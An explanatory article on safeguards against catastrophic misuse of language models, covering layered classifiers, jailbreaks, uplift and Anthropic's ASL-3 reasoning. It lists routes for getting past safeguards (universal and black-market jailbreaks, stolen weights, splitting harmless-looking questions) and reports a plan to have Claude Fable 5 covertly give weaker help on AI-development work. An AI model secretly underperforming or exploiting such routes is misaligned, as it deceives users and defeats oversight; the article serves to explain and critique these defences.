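# Safeguards against catastrophic misuse of deployed language models

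## What safeguards against catastrophic misuse are

Safeguards against catastrophic misuse are protections that developers add to their most capable language models to stop people from using them to cause very large-scale harm. A language model is an AI system that produces text or computer code in response to written requests, and the newest ones can also carry out long tasks on their own. The harms are mainly attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and severe cyberattacks. Developers train some protections into the model's responses and add others through separate software and people who review how customers use the service. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of companies that build such models, calls these protections "frontier mitigations" and reserves the term for measures against high-severity harms, especially those affecting national security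 and public safety.

### One request through a deployed model

A harmless example is enough to show how these safeguards work. Suppose a developer has decided that its model must never help anyone bake bread, and a user wants a rising schedule for a sourdough loaf.

The first safeguards apply to user accounts. The developer can turn away people in countries under sanctions and require proof of identity before giving someone access to particular capabilities. Such checks deter some people and make the rest easier to trace. But the Frontier Model Forum concedes in a brief on biological misuse that people can hide their location or use a stolen identity, and that honest users who would rather stay anonymous lose access.

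Once the user sends the request, a classifier examines it. A classifier is a separate automated system, often itself a language model, that reads requests and answers and scores how likely each is to fall in a forbidden category. If the score for "baking" is high enough, the software blocks the exchange or passes the request to a less capable model, which is called fallback. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, chose fallback for the model it released in June 2026, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

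If the request gets past the classifier, the model may still refuse it because of its refusal training. The developer trained the model on many examples of requests to decline and requests to answer, then rewarded the kinds of response that human or AI graders preferred. This training changes whether the model shares dangerous information when asked, but doesn't remove that information from the model.

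A classifier also checks the answer while the model writes it. A request that never mentions bread can still lead to kneading instructions, so checking only the request would miss some of these answers.

Finally, the exchange goes into a log. Software and staff later review the records for patterns that are not visible in any single exchange, such as one account asking about flour, yeast and oven steam over several weeks. The review may come too late to stop the first loaf, but it can still help the developer find the account responsible and the gap in the earlier layers.

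Developers can also filter a model's training texts so that it learns less about the forbidden subject. The Frontier Model Forum describes two limits to this. Much of the dangerous knowledge is also useful, so thorough filtering would make the model worse at medicine and security work, and the model may work out the missing knowledge from harmless material it did learn. Developers can also support defences outside the AI system. For instance, companies that sell made-to-order DNA can screen orders for sequences from dangerous organisms, though when the Forum wrote its biology brief, no law required this and not all companies did it.

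### Why developers combine layers

Each of these layers sometimes fails, so developers stack them so that one layer may catch a request that another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth, and OpenAI uses the same phrase for its own approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

How much a second layer helps depends on whether the layers fail on the same attempts. In a hypothetical case, refusal training fails on 1 in 10 of an attacker's attempts, and the classifiers also fail on 1 in 10. The chance of passing both layers is the chance of passing the first multiplied by the chance that an attempt that passed the first also passes the second. If the failures are independent, 1 attempt in 100 succeeds. If a disguise that gets past the model tends to get past the classifiers too, they might miss 1 in 2 of the attempts that reach them, and 1 attempt in 20 would succeed. Testing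 each layer alone therefore can't show how safe the whole system is. The Forum reports that developers test layers singly to find the weak part and in combination to see how the system behaves under realistic conditions.

When one safeguard weakens, another can still block misuse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity organisation's tests of OpenAI's newest flagship model in the weeks before release. OpenAI supplied variants of the same underlying model with different safeguards switched on. One early variant, with the biological classifiers off, rarely refused a set of requests for help in evading screening. Earlier OpenAI models had refused more often in the same condition, so refusal training had weakened on that task. Variants with the full set of safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI provided an updated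 variant that refused every request in the set. Ordinary customers would not have noticed the weakness because the full safeguards hid it, which is a reason to use several layers and to test each one separately. However, this case covers only one task and doesn't establish a failure rate for either layer.

Layers also let a developer rely more on one safeguard and less on another. The Forum observes that the more reliably a model refuses harmful requests, the fewer restrictions it may need on who can use it.

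### The basic terms

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets it to produce output its safeguards should block. Most jailbreaks work for only a question or two. A *universal jailbreak* works across most of the dangerous questions in a field, and developers worry about it far more because building a weapon takes a long chain of correct answers. When Anthropic introduced its stricter protections in 2025, it said they did not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks, or to withhold single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of a known nerve agent. It also expected people to find new jailbreaks. Its plan therefore included making jailbreaks harder, detecting them, and repairing the safeguards after one is discovered. To make repairs, staff generate artificial variations on the jailbreak and train a new classifier on them.

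A *false positive* is a harmless request that the safeguards wrongly block. In the bread example, a brewer's question about yeast might be one. False positives can be common enough that a developer changes its product to reduce them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this in August 2026, cutting the biology blocks on its general-access model by about 85 percent. Developers also keep a *safety margin*, a band of probably harmless requests that they block on purpose to miss fewer dangerous ones. Because these blocks are deliberate, they don't count as false positives.

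Both problems arise because much of the relevant knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. The biology that helps a model assist with vaccine development could also help someone modify a pathogen. The overlap is even closer in computer security, where someone who wants to repair a flaw and someone who wants to exploit it both begin by finding it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, makes the same point: AI that helps defenders find and fix weaknesses can also help attackers steal credentials and break in. No list of forbidden topics cleanly separates legitimate users from malicious ones. Constantin noted that Anthropic's model still declined dual-use work in virology and toxicology after the August loosening.

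An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public, so anyone can run and alter it. Most of the safeguards described above depend on the model staying on the developer's computers while customers send requests to it. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no account to check or logs to review, and the user can leave out the classifiers. The effects of refusal training remain in the published parameters, but according to the Frontier Model Forum, further training can undo them quickly, sometimes with only dozens of examples.

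### The dangers covered, and why these

The list is deliberately short because developers reserve heavy protections for areas where one successful attack could harm a great many people and where a capable model might remove the obstacle that now holds attackers back. Models can also help people commit fraud, harassment and many other harms, which developers address with ordinary usage policies.

Much of the obstacle to making biological and chemical weapons is expertise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models (a system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model) distinguishes two levels of danger. At the lower level, CB-1, a model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. At the higher level, CB-2, it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic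 judged, "with some uncertainty", that its model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The abbreviation CBRN also includes radiological and nuclear weapons, but the thresholds in the newest documents from Anthropic and OpenAI cover chemical and biological ones.

Cyberattacks differ because a model can write an attack program that may be ready to run, while a would-be poisoner with a correct recipe must still do the laboratory work. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, the model, which OpenAI released in 2026, found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them. "Critical" is the top level on OpenAI's scale of dangerous ability.

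When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that without safeguards, people could misuse the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity "to cause serious damage" (quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*). The company also said that models of this class can give guidance in cybersecurity and research biology beyond what conventional online sources offer. This comparison matters because a model that only repeats a textbook adds little to the danger.

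The Frontier Model Forum adds one more domain to these: AI systems that act dangerously on their own, for example by conducting AI research without human control. Some of the same tools, especially monitoring, help there too. But this is a different problem from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the model to cause harm.

### From the 2023 frameworks to Claude Opus 4

Early safeguards were mostly refusal training, which developers applied to all kinds of unwanted content. The idea of a separate, stronger set of safeguards for catastrophic harms took shape in 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September of that year, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published between the two, recommended the same basic scheme to the whole industry, in which a developer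 sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific protections at each one, and prepares to pause development or deployment if those protections are not in place. Deciding in advance is useful because a company that already has a finished, profitable model has a strong incentive to conclude that its existing safeguards are enough.

The heavier tier remained a plan for well over a year, during which Anthropic released all its models under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). The protections against misuse at this level included training models to refuse dangerous CBRN requests. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025, Anthropic decided that the model did not need the next level, but acknowledged that a model in the near future might.

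Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model under Anthropic's ASL-3 standard. Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require the standard, though it had not established that it was. Its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure it needed. The new protections against misuse covered only CBRN weapons. Anthropic supplemented refusal training with classifiers that checked requests and answers in real time, a monitoring system that included rewards for outsiders who found jailbreaks, and procedures for fixing vulnerabilities quickly.

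Under ASL-3, Anthropic also put in place more than 100 security controls, which customers never see, to prevent theft of the model's weights. A thief with the weights could run the model without any of the other protections. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's secure systems. Because the weight files are so large, an intruder would need a long time to copy a whole model and would run a greater risk of detection. Anthropic described these limits as preliminary.

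OpenAI took a similar step two months later. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card* of July 2025, it announced that it was treating ChatGPT agent, a new product that could browse the web and run code for users, as "High" in biological and chemical capability. It also switched on the safeguards its framework set for that level.

### Who runs such safeguards at the end of 2026

Anthropic now sells one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released on 9 November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that they differ only in their safeguards, mainly those for biology and cybersecurity. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations that want Mythos for security work or biomedical research must apply, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company says Fable's safeguards allow it to offer such a capable model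 to everyone. Cybersecurity, which ASL-3 did not cover in 2025, is now a main focus of the safeguards alongside biology.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI rated both as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capability, and wrote that it had applied "our strongest safeguards yet" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at the Critical level it must have safeguards even during development. The system card also reports that OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had slipped during development and adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in response. Mowshowitz credits the company for reporting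 this plainly but judges that the adjustment only partly made up for the slippage.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. According to the Forum, every member has set out measures against large-scale misuse in its own framework. These frameworks describe what companies promise to do, so they are weaker evidence than tests of the finished product. The Forum also notes that they list general techniques, such as refusal training and monitoring requests and answers, without specifying which are well suited to biological risks.

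## How they differ from content moderation

Content moderation, in which an online service judges whether posts, images or messages break its rules, also routinely uses classifiers, forbidden categories and account bans. The rules usually cover hate, harassment, sexual material and false information. The European Union's Digital Services Act, as reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*, defines content moderation as what online services do to detect, identify and address illegal content or information that conflicts with their terms. *The Virtues of Moderation* (Grimmelmann, 2015) defines moderation more broadly, as the mechanisms that structure participation in a community "to facilitate cooperation and prevent abuse". Moderators in this sense look after a shared space, and the material they remove need not be dangerous. *Content Moderation*, a libertarian overview,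 gives the example of a gardening forum that excludes posts on other topics.

Safeguards against catastrophic misuse differ from content moderation on six points.

| | Content moderation | Safeguards against catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer judges | Expression: what a text or image says or shows | Capability: what an answer would enable someone to do |
| Measure of harm | The item itself | Uplift over the tools a person already has |
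| Unit | Usually one post, image or message | A project that may last weeks |
| Adversary | Mostly ordinary users, with some organised abusers | A skilled attacker who keeps trying |
| Cost of one miss | Usually limited | Possibly thousands of deaths |
| Who writes the rules | The platform, within the law | The developer, increasingly with governments and other companies |

Most of these differences follow from the way each practice measures harm. A moderator can recognise a racist insult by reading it, and the insult is no less harmful because other websites carry it. Misuse safeguards depend on *uplift*, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools they already have. Under its framework, OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if the outcome would be "net new", so that people could not achieve it at the same scale or cost without advanced AI. Similarly, Anthropic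 wants Claude Fable 5 to refuse to find software flaws that other widely available models can't find, and is much less concerned about flaws they can find. A forbidden request could therefore become acceptable once other models catch up.

Reviewers looking for catastrophic misuse also often have to examine more material than content moderators do. Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 protections at help with extended weapons projects, from start to finish. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic says its chemical and biological tests likewise follow long, multi-step tasks instead of single questions and answers. Content moderators also look for patterns across posts, such as networks of fake accounts, but they can usually judge a single post on its own.

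An attacker's persistence matters more for misuse safeguards than for content moderation, because one success may be enough. If a platform's filter catches 95 of every 100 hateful posts, readers see far fewer of them, and moderators can delete many of the others later. If a weapons safeguard also stops 95 of every 100 attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 99.4 percent, of succeeding at least once. One answer is still far from a finished weapon, but nobody can delete it once the attacker has copied it.

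OpenAI defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It also requires that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. A developer may reasonably keep a wide safety margin against losses this large, but a social network that did the same would remove a lot of ordinary conversation for little benefit.

Platforms mostly write their own terms and apply them alongside national law. Developers also write their own misuse frameworks, but outsiders now have a larger role in them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on safety laws for advanced AI and on guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company is drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and has promised the US government early access to test its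 models and safeguards.

### Cases near the boundary

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards do not target facts such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent, because these give almost no uplift by themselves. A moderator working from a list of banned topics might well remove the formula. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers are imperfect and may sometimes block questions about such facts anyway, and a user whose question was blocked could fairly complain that the safeguard had behaved like a banned-word list.

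Fraud is treated as a content moderation problem, although it does far more damage in an ordinary year than chemical weapons do. Anthropic leaves fraud and scams out of the scope of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers unless they involve malicious software or some other cyber element. A deceptive email that asks for a bank transfer is therefore out of scope, while one that delivers a malicious program is prohibited. Separate classifiers cover some of the excluded activities. Developers can also act after the misuse has happened. When Anthropic (2025) found people using Claude to get and keep technical jobs for which they lacked the knowledge, it banned the accounts, improved its tools for recognising the scheme and informed the authorities. Acting afterwards suits fraud because the harm accumulates through many small offences, each of which gives investigators another chance to catch the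 offender.

Instructions for making an ordinary illegal drug are harder to classify. The user is asking for a capability, and the work may require some of the same laboratory skills as making a chemical weapon. But a batch of the drug doesn't threaten thousands of people at once, so the request falls well below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. The natural safeguard is refusal training, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes training the model to decline help with harmful illegal activities in general. A chemistry classifier might also block the request, since those on Fable 5 respond to a broad range of chemistry. Many other requests for harmful but limited help also fall between content moderation and catastrophic misuse.

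In conversations about self-harm, the user is usually the person in danger rather than an attacker, and a flat refusal can make things worse. A weapons safeguard aims to end the conversation, but here the aim is to improve it. Anthropic works with ThroughLine, an organisation that provides online crisis support, to help Claude respond carefully rather than always decline. The June 2026 system card reported that the new model handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors, and that Anthropic had largely corrected this by changing the standing instructions in its chat product.

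Companies handle child sexual abuse material as moderation, though it is among the gravest things a service can encounter. Anthropic compares a digital fingerprint of each image that users upload to its own products against databases of known abuse images. Each abuse image records a crime, and sharing it harms the child again, so a single image is enough to justify action, whether or not the user could have found it elsewhere. The material belongs with moderation because of how a reviewer recognises the harm, not because it is less serious than a weapon.

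Developers also move the boundary between catastrophic misuse and content moderation. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers covered by its framework for severe harm. It said it would instead use its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations, which are much closer to moderation. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who said that OpenAI no longer seemed to treat persuasion as a core risk and that AI's power to persuade in politics was still "a contested issue". Which side a harm falls on depends partly on how bad, new and measurable the company judges it to be.

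### Shared tools and teams

Within a company, safeguards against catastrophic misuse and content moderation overlap much more than they appear to in the table. At Anthropic in 2025, one Safeguards team dealt with child safety, election integrity, fraud, cyberattacks and weapons. It ran many classifiers, most of them versions of Claude instructed or trained to recognise one kind of violation. It could warn a user or close an account for any of these reasons. OpenAI likewise says its safety systems cover many harms below its framework's threshold for severe harm.

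Researchers also use the same vocabulary for both. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces a classifier called LLaDA-Guard, uses "content moderation" for all screening of requests to a language model and its answers. The trust-and-safety professionals in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) use the term in its older sense. They expect AI to help flag child abuse material, harassment and misinformation, and some think people will still have to judge the less clear cases.

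The classifiers are not interchangeable, however, even though they share a method. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested how well two classifiers built to screen conversations with AI systems applied the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard 4, which was trained on a fixed list of unsafe categories, did consistently worse than the general-purpose model it was built from. The other classifier, Shieldstral, which can follow different policies, caught most of the posts that broke the rules but also flagged too many harmless ones. Both classifiers cover broad ideas of unsafe content, so the result is weak evidence about a classifier built only for weapons. But it suggests that training a classifier on one set of rules can make it worse at applying another.

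Users can tell a safeguard against catastrophic misuse from ordinary content moderation only if the developer tells them why it blocked a request. Customers who reach Fable 5 through their own software receive a category with each refusal, so a researcher can see whether the biology safeguard or something else blocked the request. In June 2026, Anthropic excluded one category from this labelling.

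### The hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026 with new safeguards in four areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of advanced AI. *Distillation* means training a second model on the first one's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic was concerned that a copy could spread nearly the same abilities without the original's protections. The development of advanced AI included the systems that companies use to train large models and the design of specialised chips.

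Anthropic told users when it had passed a request in the first three areas to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but it planned not to tell them when it limited Fable's help with AI development. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the relevant passage of the original system card. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the request, adjusting the model's internal activity as it worked, or using a version with a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

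Anthropic wanted the restriction because it feared speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar dangers with weaker safeguards, though it admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, but without enforcement, the companies most willing to break the terms would have gained the most. In a statement that appears in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic gave a separate reason for keeping the restriction secret. It said a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden safeguard could be narrower, block fewer harmless requests by mistake and be ready sooner.

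Critics objected within hours. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible biology and cybersecurity filters, though he found them frustrating. He objected that the company was misleading its own customers, and called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling the user "categorically misaligned AI". He also asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier and a notice, as it had elsewhere, and suspected that the restriction had more to do with protecting its lead than with safety.

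Goldman (2026) reported other objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House technology policy adviser, argued that "secret sabotage" would strengthen the old suspicion that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research, so the technology would keep advancing while power became more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical researchers whose projects include building AI.

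Anthropic ended the secrecy the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune, and apologised. The company kept the restriction but said it would now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give a reason to customers using their own software. It warned that users might see more mistaken blocks while it refined the new classifiers. On 11 June it revised the system card to match. Willison welcomed the notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Mowshowitz was more sympathetic in his review of the system card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that a company may legitimately refuse to help its competitors, even for commercial reasons, and that the serious mistake was hiding the refusal.

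Both restrictions were still in place in the autumn. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists distillation and "a narrow set" of AI development tasks among the reasons that Fable 5 and 5.1 may pass a request to an Opus model, with a notice each time. As with biology, Anthropic charges for requests in these two categories even when it blocks them before the model has written anything. The company says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

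Like a misuse safeguard, the restriction on AI development withholds a capability from someone who would gain a lot from it. But an engineer at a rival company isn't planning an attack, so any catastrophe would have to come later, through another model and probably another person's decision. Anthropic also benefits commercially from the restriction, and called the limits "competitive use safeguards" in the system card's chapter on the model's welfare. Lambert's suspicion about the motive is hard to prove, but Anthropic's safety argument for this restriction is clearly weaker than its argument for the weapons safeguards.

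Whether to hide a safeguard from users is a separate issue, and it could arise with weapons too. The Frontier Model Forum lists covertly slowing or weakening answers among experimental measures against people who persistently seek help with biological weapons. A would-be attacker who didn't realise the answers were useless would lose time, whereas one who was refused would know to try another approach. The Forum also warns that the measure could "severely mislead legitimate users" if applied to the wrong person. A scientist who is refused can look elsewhere, but may unknowingly build on a subtly poor answer. Since every classifier sometimes flags the wrong people, this is a strong reason for visible notices even where the danger is real.

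### The argument that these safeguards are censorship

The Fable 5 episode gave new support to people who suspect that the word "safety" is used to make control over information sound respectable. Their argument has four premises, which come from several writers, most of whom were thinking of AI laws or of chatbot rules on hate speech and misinformation.

1. What a language model writes is expression, or at least information that people have a right to receive. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) defends this claim under the US constitution's guarantee of free speech. It relies mainly on the audience's right to information, so it doesn't matter that no human is speaking. FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* compares AI to the printing press and the camera, as a tool with which people communicate and learn.
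2. A few companies' models increasingly stand between people and what they read. Mchangama expects this to grow as companies build AI into search engines, email and word processors.
3. Misuse safeguards withhold lawful information from people who have done nothing wrong, because of what some other person might do with it.
4. Governments press companies to withhold things. Mchangama describes a US senator telling Google to shut down a model that had invented defamatory stories about her. Google disabled consumer access to it the next day.

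According to this argument, if all four are true, private companies are suppressing lawful information on a large scale, partly at the state's urging, and "censorship" is the right word for it.

Censorship in the ordinary sense targets ideas, which a weapons safeguard doesn't need to do. A user can argue that governments should stockpile cyberweapons, or abolish them, without asking the model to build one. Anthropic's list of harmless uses for its cybersecurity classifiers includes news, policy discussion, past vulnerabilities and anything a textbook would cover. Rules on hate speech and misinformation, by contrast, judge what a text says. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *AI chatbots refuse to produce ‘controversial’ output* (2024) describes a review of six chatbots' policies that found such rules too vague and too broad by the standards of international human rights law. That criticism doesn't apply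 to a rule against working attack programs. A defender of the safeguards can accept that a model's answers are expression, since the US guarantee of free speech restricts the government and a company that declines to write something is using its own freedom. But this does little to answer people who worry about private power, so the defense has to rest on what the safeguards block.

The reply works best for computer code, which does something when a person runs it. It works less well for biology, where the capability a developer wants to withhold may consist entirely of explanation, the kind of speech that free-speech principles most clearly protect. Defenders of the safeguards then have to argue that the possible harm is large and that the public loses little if the model withholds a narrow set of instructions.

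That loss is larger than the stated aim suggests. Fable 5's classifiers block penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a client's systems with permission, as well as many requests in the safety margin. The people who make these requests are mostly doing lawful work, so the third premise is largely true. Defenders of the classifiers can answer that they block kinds of task, not opinions, and that vetted users can apply for wider access, but they cannot claim that the blocks affect only would-be attackers.

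The critics' best evidence is a case of government pressure. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government imposed export controls on it. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Yet when Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, so by its own account the behaviour had given attackers nothing new. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. Government pressure had led Anthropic to withhold lawful help that people could get elsewhere, which is hard to justify by uplift.

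Nobody in that dispute was trying to suppress an opinion. By contrast, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reports that leading models are less willing to criticise governments that restrict free expression. Refusing to write a protest flyer does nothing to protect people from weapons, so a developer who defended that refusal as a safeguard against catastrophe could rightly be accused of censorship.

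## Uplift and the attacker the safeguards are built for

Misuse safeguards depend on a measure called uplift, which is how much access to the model changes a person's chance of success. If p₁ is the chance with the model and p₀ is the chance with only their other tools, uplift is p₁ − p₀.

Measured uplift depends on the baseline, which is what an attacker could use without the model. Researchers usually include a search engine. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, define uplift "relative to public tools alone", and their comparison group had ordinary internet search. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) takes the sorts of tools attackers had in 2023 as its baseline and counts as harm only what advanced AI adds to them. The baseline can also include the best models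 that anyone can already download, and uplift can then disappear for some questions. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), for example, a molecular biologist graded answers to one laboratory question and scored two open-weight models above Claude Opus 5.

Suppose a novice has a 2 percent chance of finishing some project with a search engine, 9 percent with last year's public models and 10 percent with the newest model. The newest model's uplift is 8 percentage points over the search engine but only 1 point over the public models. If every developer compares its model with its rivals' latest, each can truthfully report that it adds almost nothing, although together they have made the novice five times as likely to succeed. A baseline fixed in 2023 prevents this, but the developer then goes on blocking answers people can get elsewhere, which makes the model somewhat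 less useful to legitimate users and stops hardly any attackers.

### Anthropic's argument for ASL-3

The attacker in Anthropic's report is a person or group with a basic scientific or technical education who wants to obtain, make or use a CBRN weapon. Anthropic developed this profile with the consulting firm Deloitte, SecureBio, and experts at a Frontier Model Forum workshop.

1. A non-expert needs substantial help throughout such a project: dozens of questions over weeks or months.
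2. To get that help past the safeguards, the attacker needs a universal jailbreak that is also "highly effective", meaning that it leaves the answers nearly as accurate and detailed as those of an unprotected model.
3. Classifiers make such jailbreaks hard to find. Rewards for reporting them, monitoring and quick repairs make the ones that do appear short-lived.
4. Few non-experts will therefore get the sustained help they need, and most of the risk that the model adds goes away.

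One practical reason for this choice of target was that universal jailbreaks were widely available when Anthropic committed to the ASL-3 standard, and almost anyone could use them. Classifiers that blocked these jailbreaks would remove the easiest way to misuse the model, even if harder ways remained.

The report considers seven routes by which an attacker might get sustained help.

| Route | Why Anthropic thought the safeguards adequate |
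|---|---|
| 1. Using a publicly known universal jailbreak | Such jailbreaks should be rare, tend to weaken the answers, and staff can repair most of them quickly |
| 2. Finding a universal jailbreak and keeping it secret | The attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters and everyone who posts jailbreaks online |
| 3. Getting a secret jailbreak from someone else, perhaps on a black market | The seller would have to keep it from Anthropic, and the purchase could expose the buyer |
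| 4. Exploiting a customer's exemption from the classifiers | Anthropic vets and monitors these customers and looks out for leaked credentials |
| 5. Stealing the model's weights | Security controls would defeat the vast majority of attackers |
| 6. Using an unprotected copy that someone else stole | The thief would have to distribute it widely before Anthropic noticed and acted |
| 7. Asking only harmless-looking questions | Anthropic designed the classifiers to catch this too |

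Anthropic considered the public jailbreak by far the most likely route and the other six unlikely. It expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". It treated any period when the output classifiers failed and let harmful answers through as similar to such a day, but worse.

That figure is a forecast, and Anthropic published no calculation behind it. How much protection it implies depends on how the attacker works. An attacker who needs help on 30 separate days, because each failed experiment raises new questions, would have to spread the project over 150 to 300 days, while one who can save up questions needs only one day when a jailbreak is available. If a jailbreak were available on 1 day in 10, independently of other days, the chance of at least one such day in a month would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. The argument therefore depends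 more on the attacker needing help over a long period than on the number of questions, since a person can ask dozens in an afternoon.

### Objections to the premises

Anthropic acknowledged this weakness, writing that a non-expert might get a good plan from the model in a short time and then spend weeks carrying it out without further help. The company said it was "not in a position to have a confident view" on how likely this was. It provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis because it believed anyone with months to spend would gain far more from continuing advice. That assumption would not hold for cyberattacks, which ASL-3 did not cover, because a single answer may be enough for an attack.

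Trained people need less help than the attacker in Anthropic's argument. A jailbreak that works for two or three questions is little use to a novice who has fifty, but it could supply the one step a virologist is missing. Experts do have gaps that a model could fill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that virologists answered 22.1 percent of specialised troubleshooting questions correctly in their own areas, while the best model at the time of the test answered 43.8 percent. The review also singles out insiders, who can use their legitimate access to get around identity checks, authorisation and monitoring.

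A ratio can be a misleading measure of uplift for governments with weapons programmes. Chan and colleagues expect states to gain less in relative terms because they can already do so much, but warn that a modest improvement may matter more when specialists and advanced laboratories can use it. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5 percent and a state laboratory's from 60 to 66 percent. The novice's chance grows fivefold and the laboratory's by a tenth, but the laboratory gains 6 percentage points and the novice 0.4. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that draws a similar distinction, in which cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but other countries mostly have to deter a state. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports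 that Anthropic has already linked significant dual-use biology research on its models to "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls".

Harmless-looking questions are harder still to deal with. In the bread example, a brewer might ask about yeast, an electrician about oven thermostats and a nutritionist about gluten, but one person could ask all three questions and combine the answers. A classifier strict enough to block each question would also block the three professionals. An attacker can also spread the questions over several companies' models, so that no company sees the whole set. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier trials for overlooking this possibility. Anthropic's reasoning is thinner on this route than on the other six. It replies that it designed its classifiers to block harmful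 uplift from benign questions, but gives no evidence that they do so.

Anthropic also conceded in the report that the possibility of AI helping people make and use CBRN weapons "remains uncertain and not yet empirically established", and that nobody could put a well-grounded number on it. It therefore interpreted its own standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths. It acknowledged that others might interpret the standard as requiring protection against every path, or complete protection against the likely ones. It said its protection was weaker where an attacker needs only a little guidance or chooses a kind of weapon the classifiers don't target. Anthropic also kept the details of its threat models internal, which is understandable given the subject, but outsiders therefore can't check the claim about weeks of guidance, on which most of the rest of the argument depends.

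### Trials on paper and on screen

Chan and colleagues summarise two early trials that found little uplift. In an OpenAI study of 100 people, GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over the internet, too small to distinguish from chance. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model. RAND used models from the summer of 2023, so we can infer very little from its result about the models on sale now.

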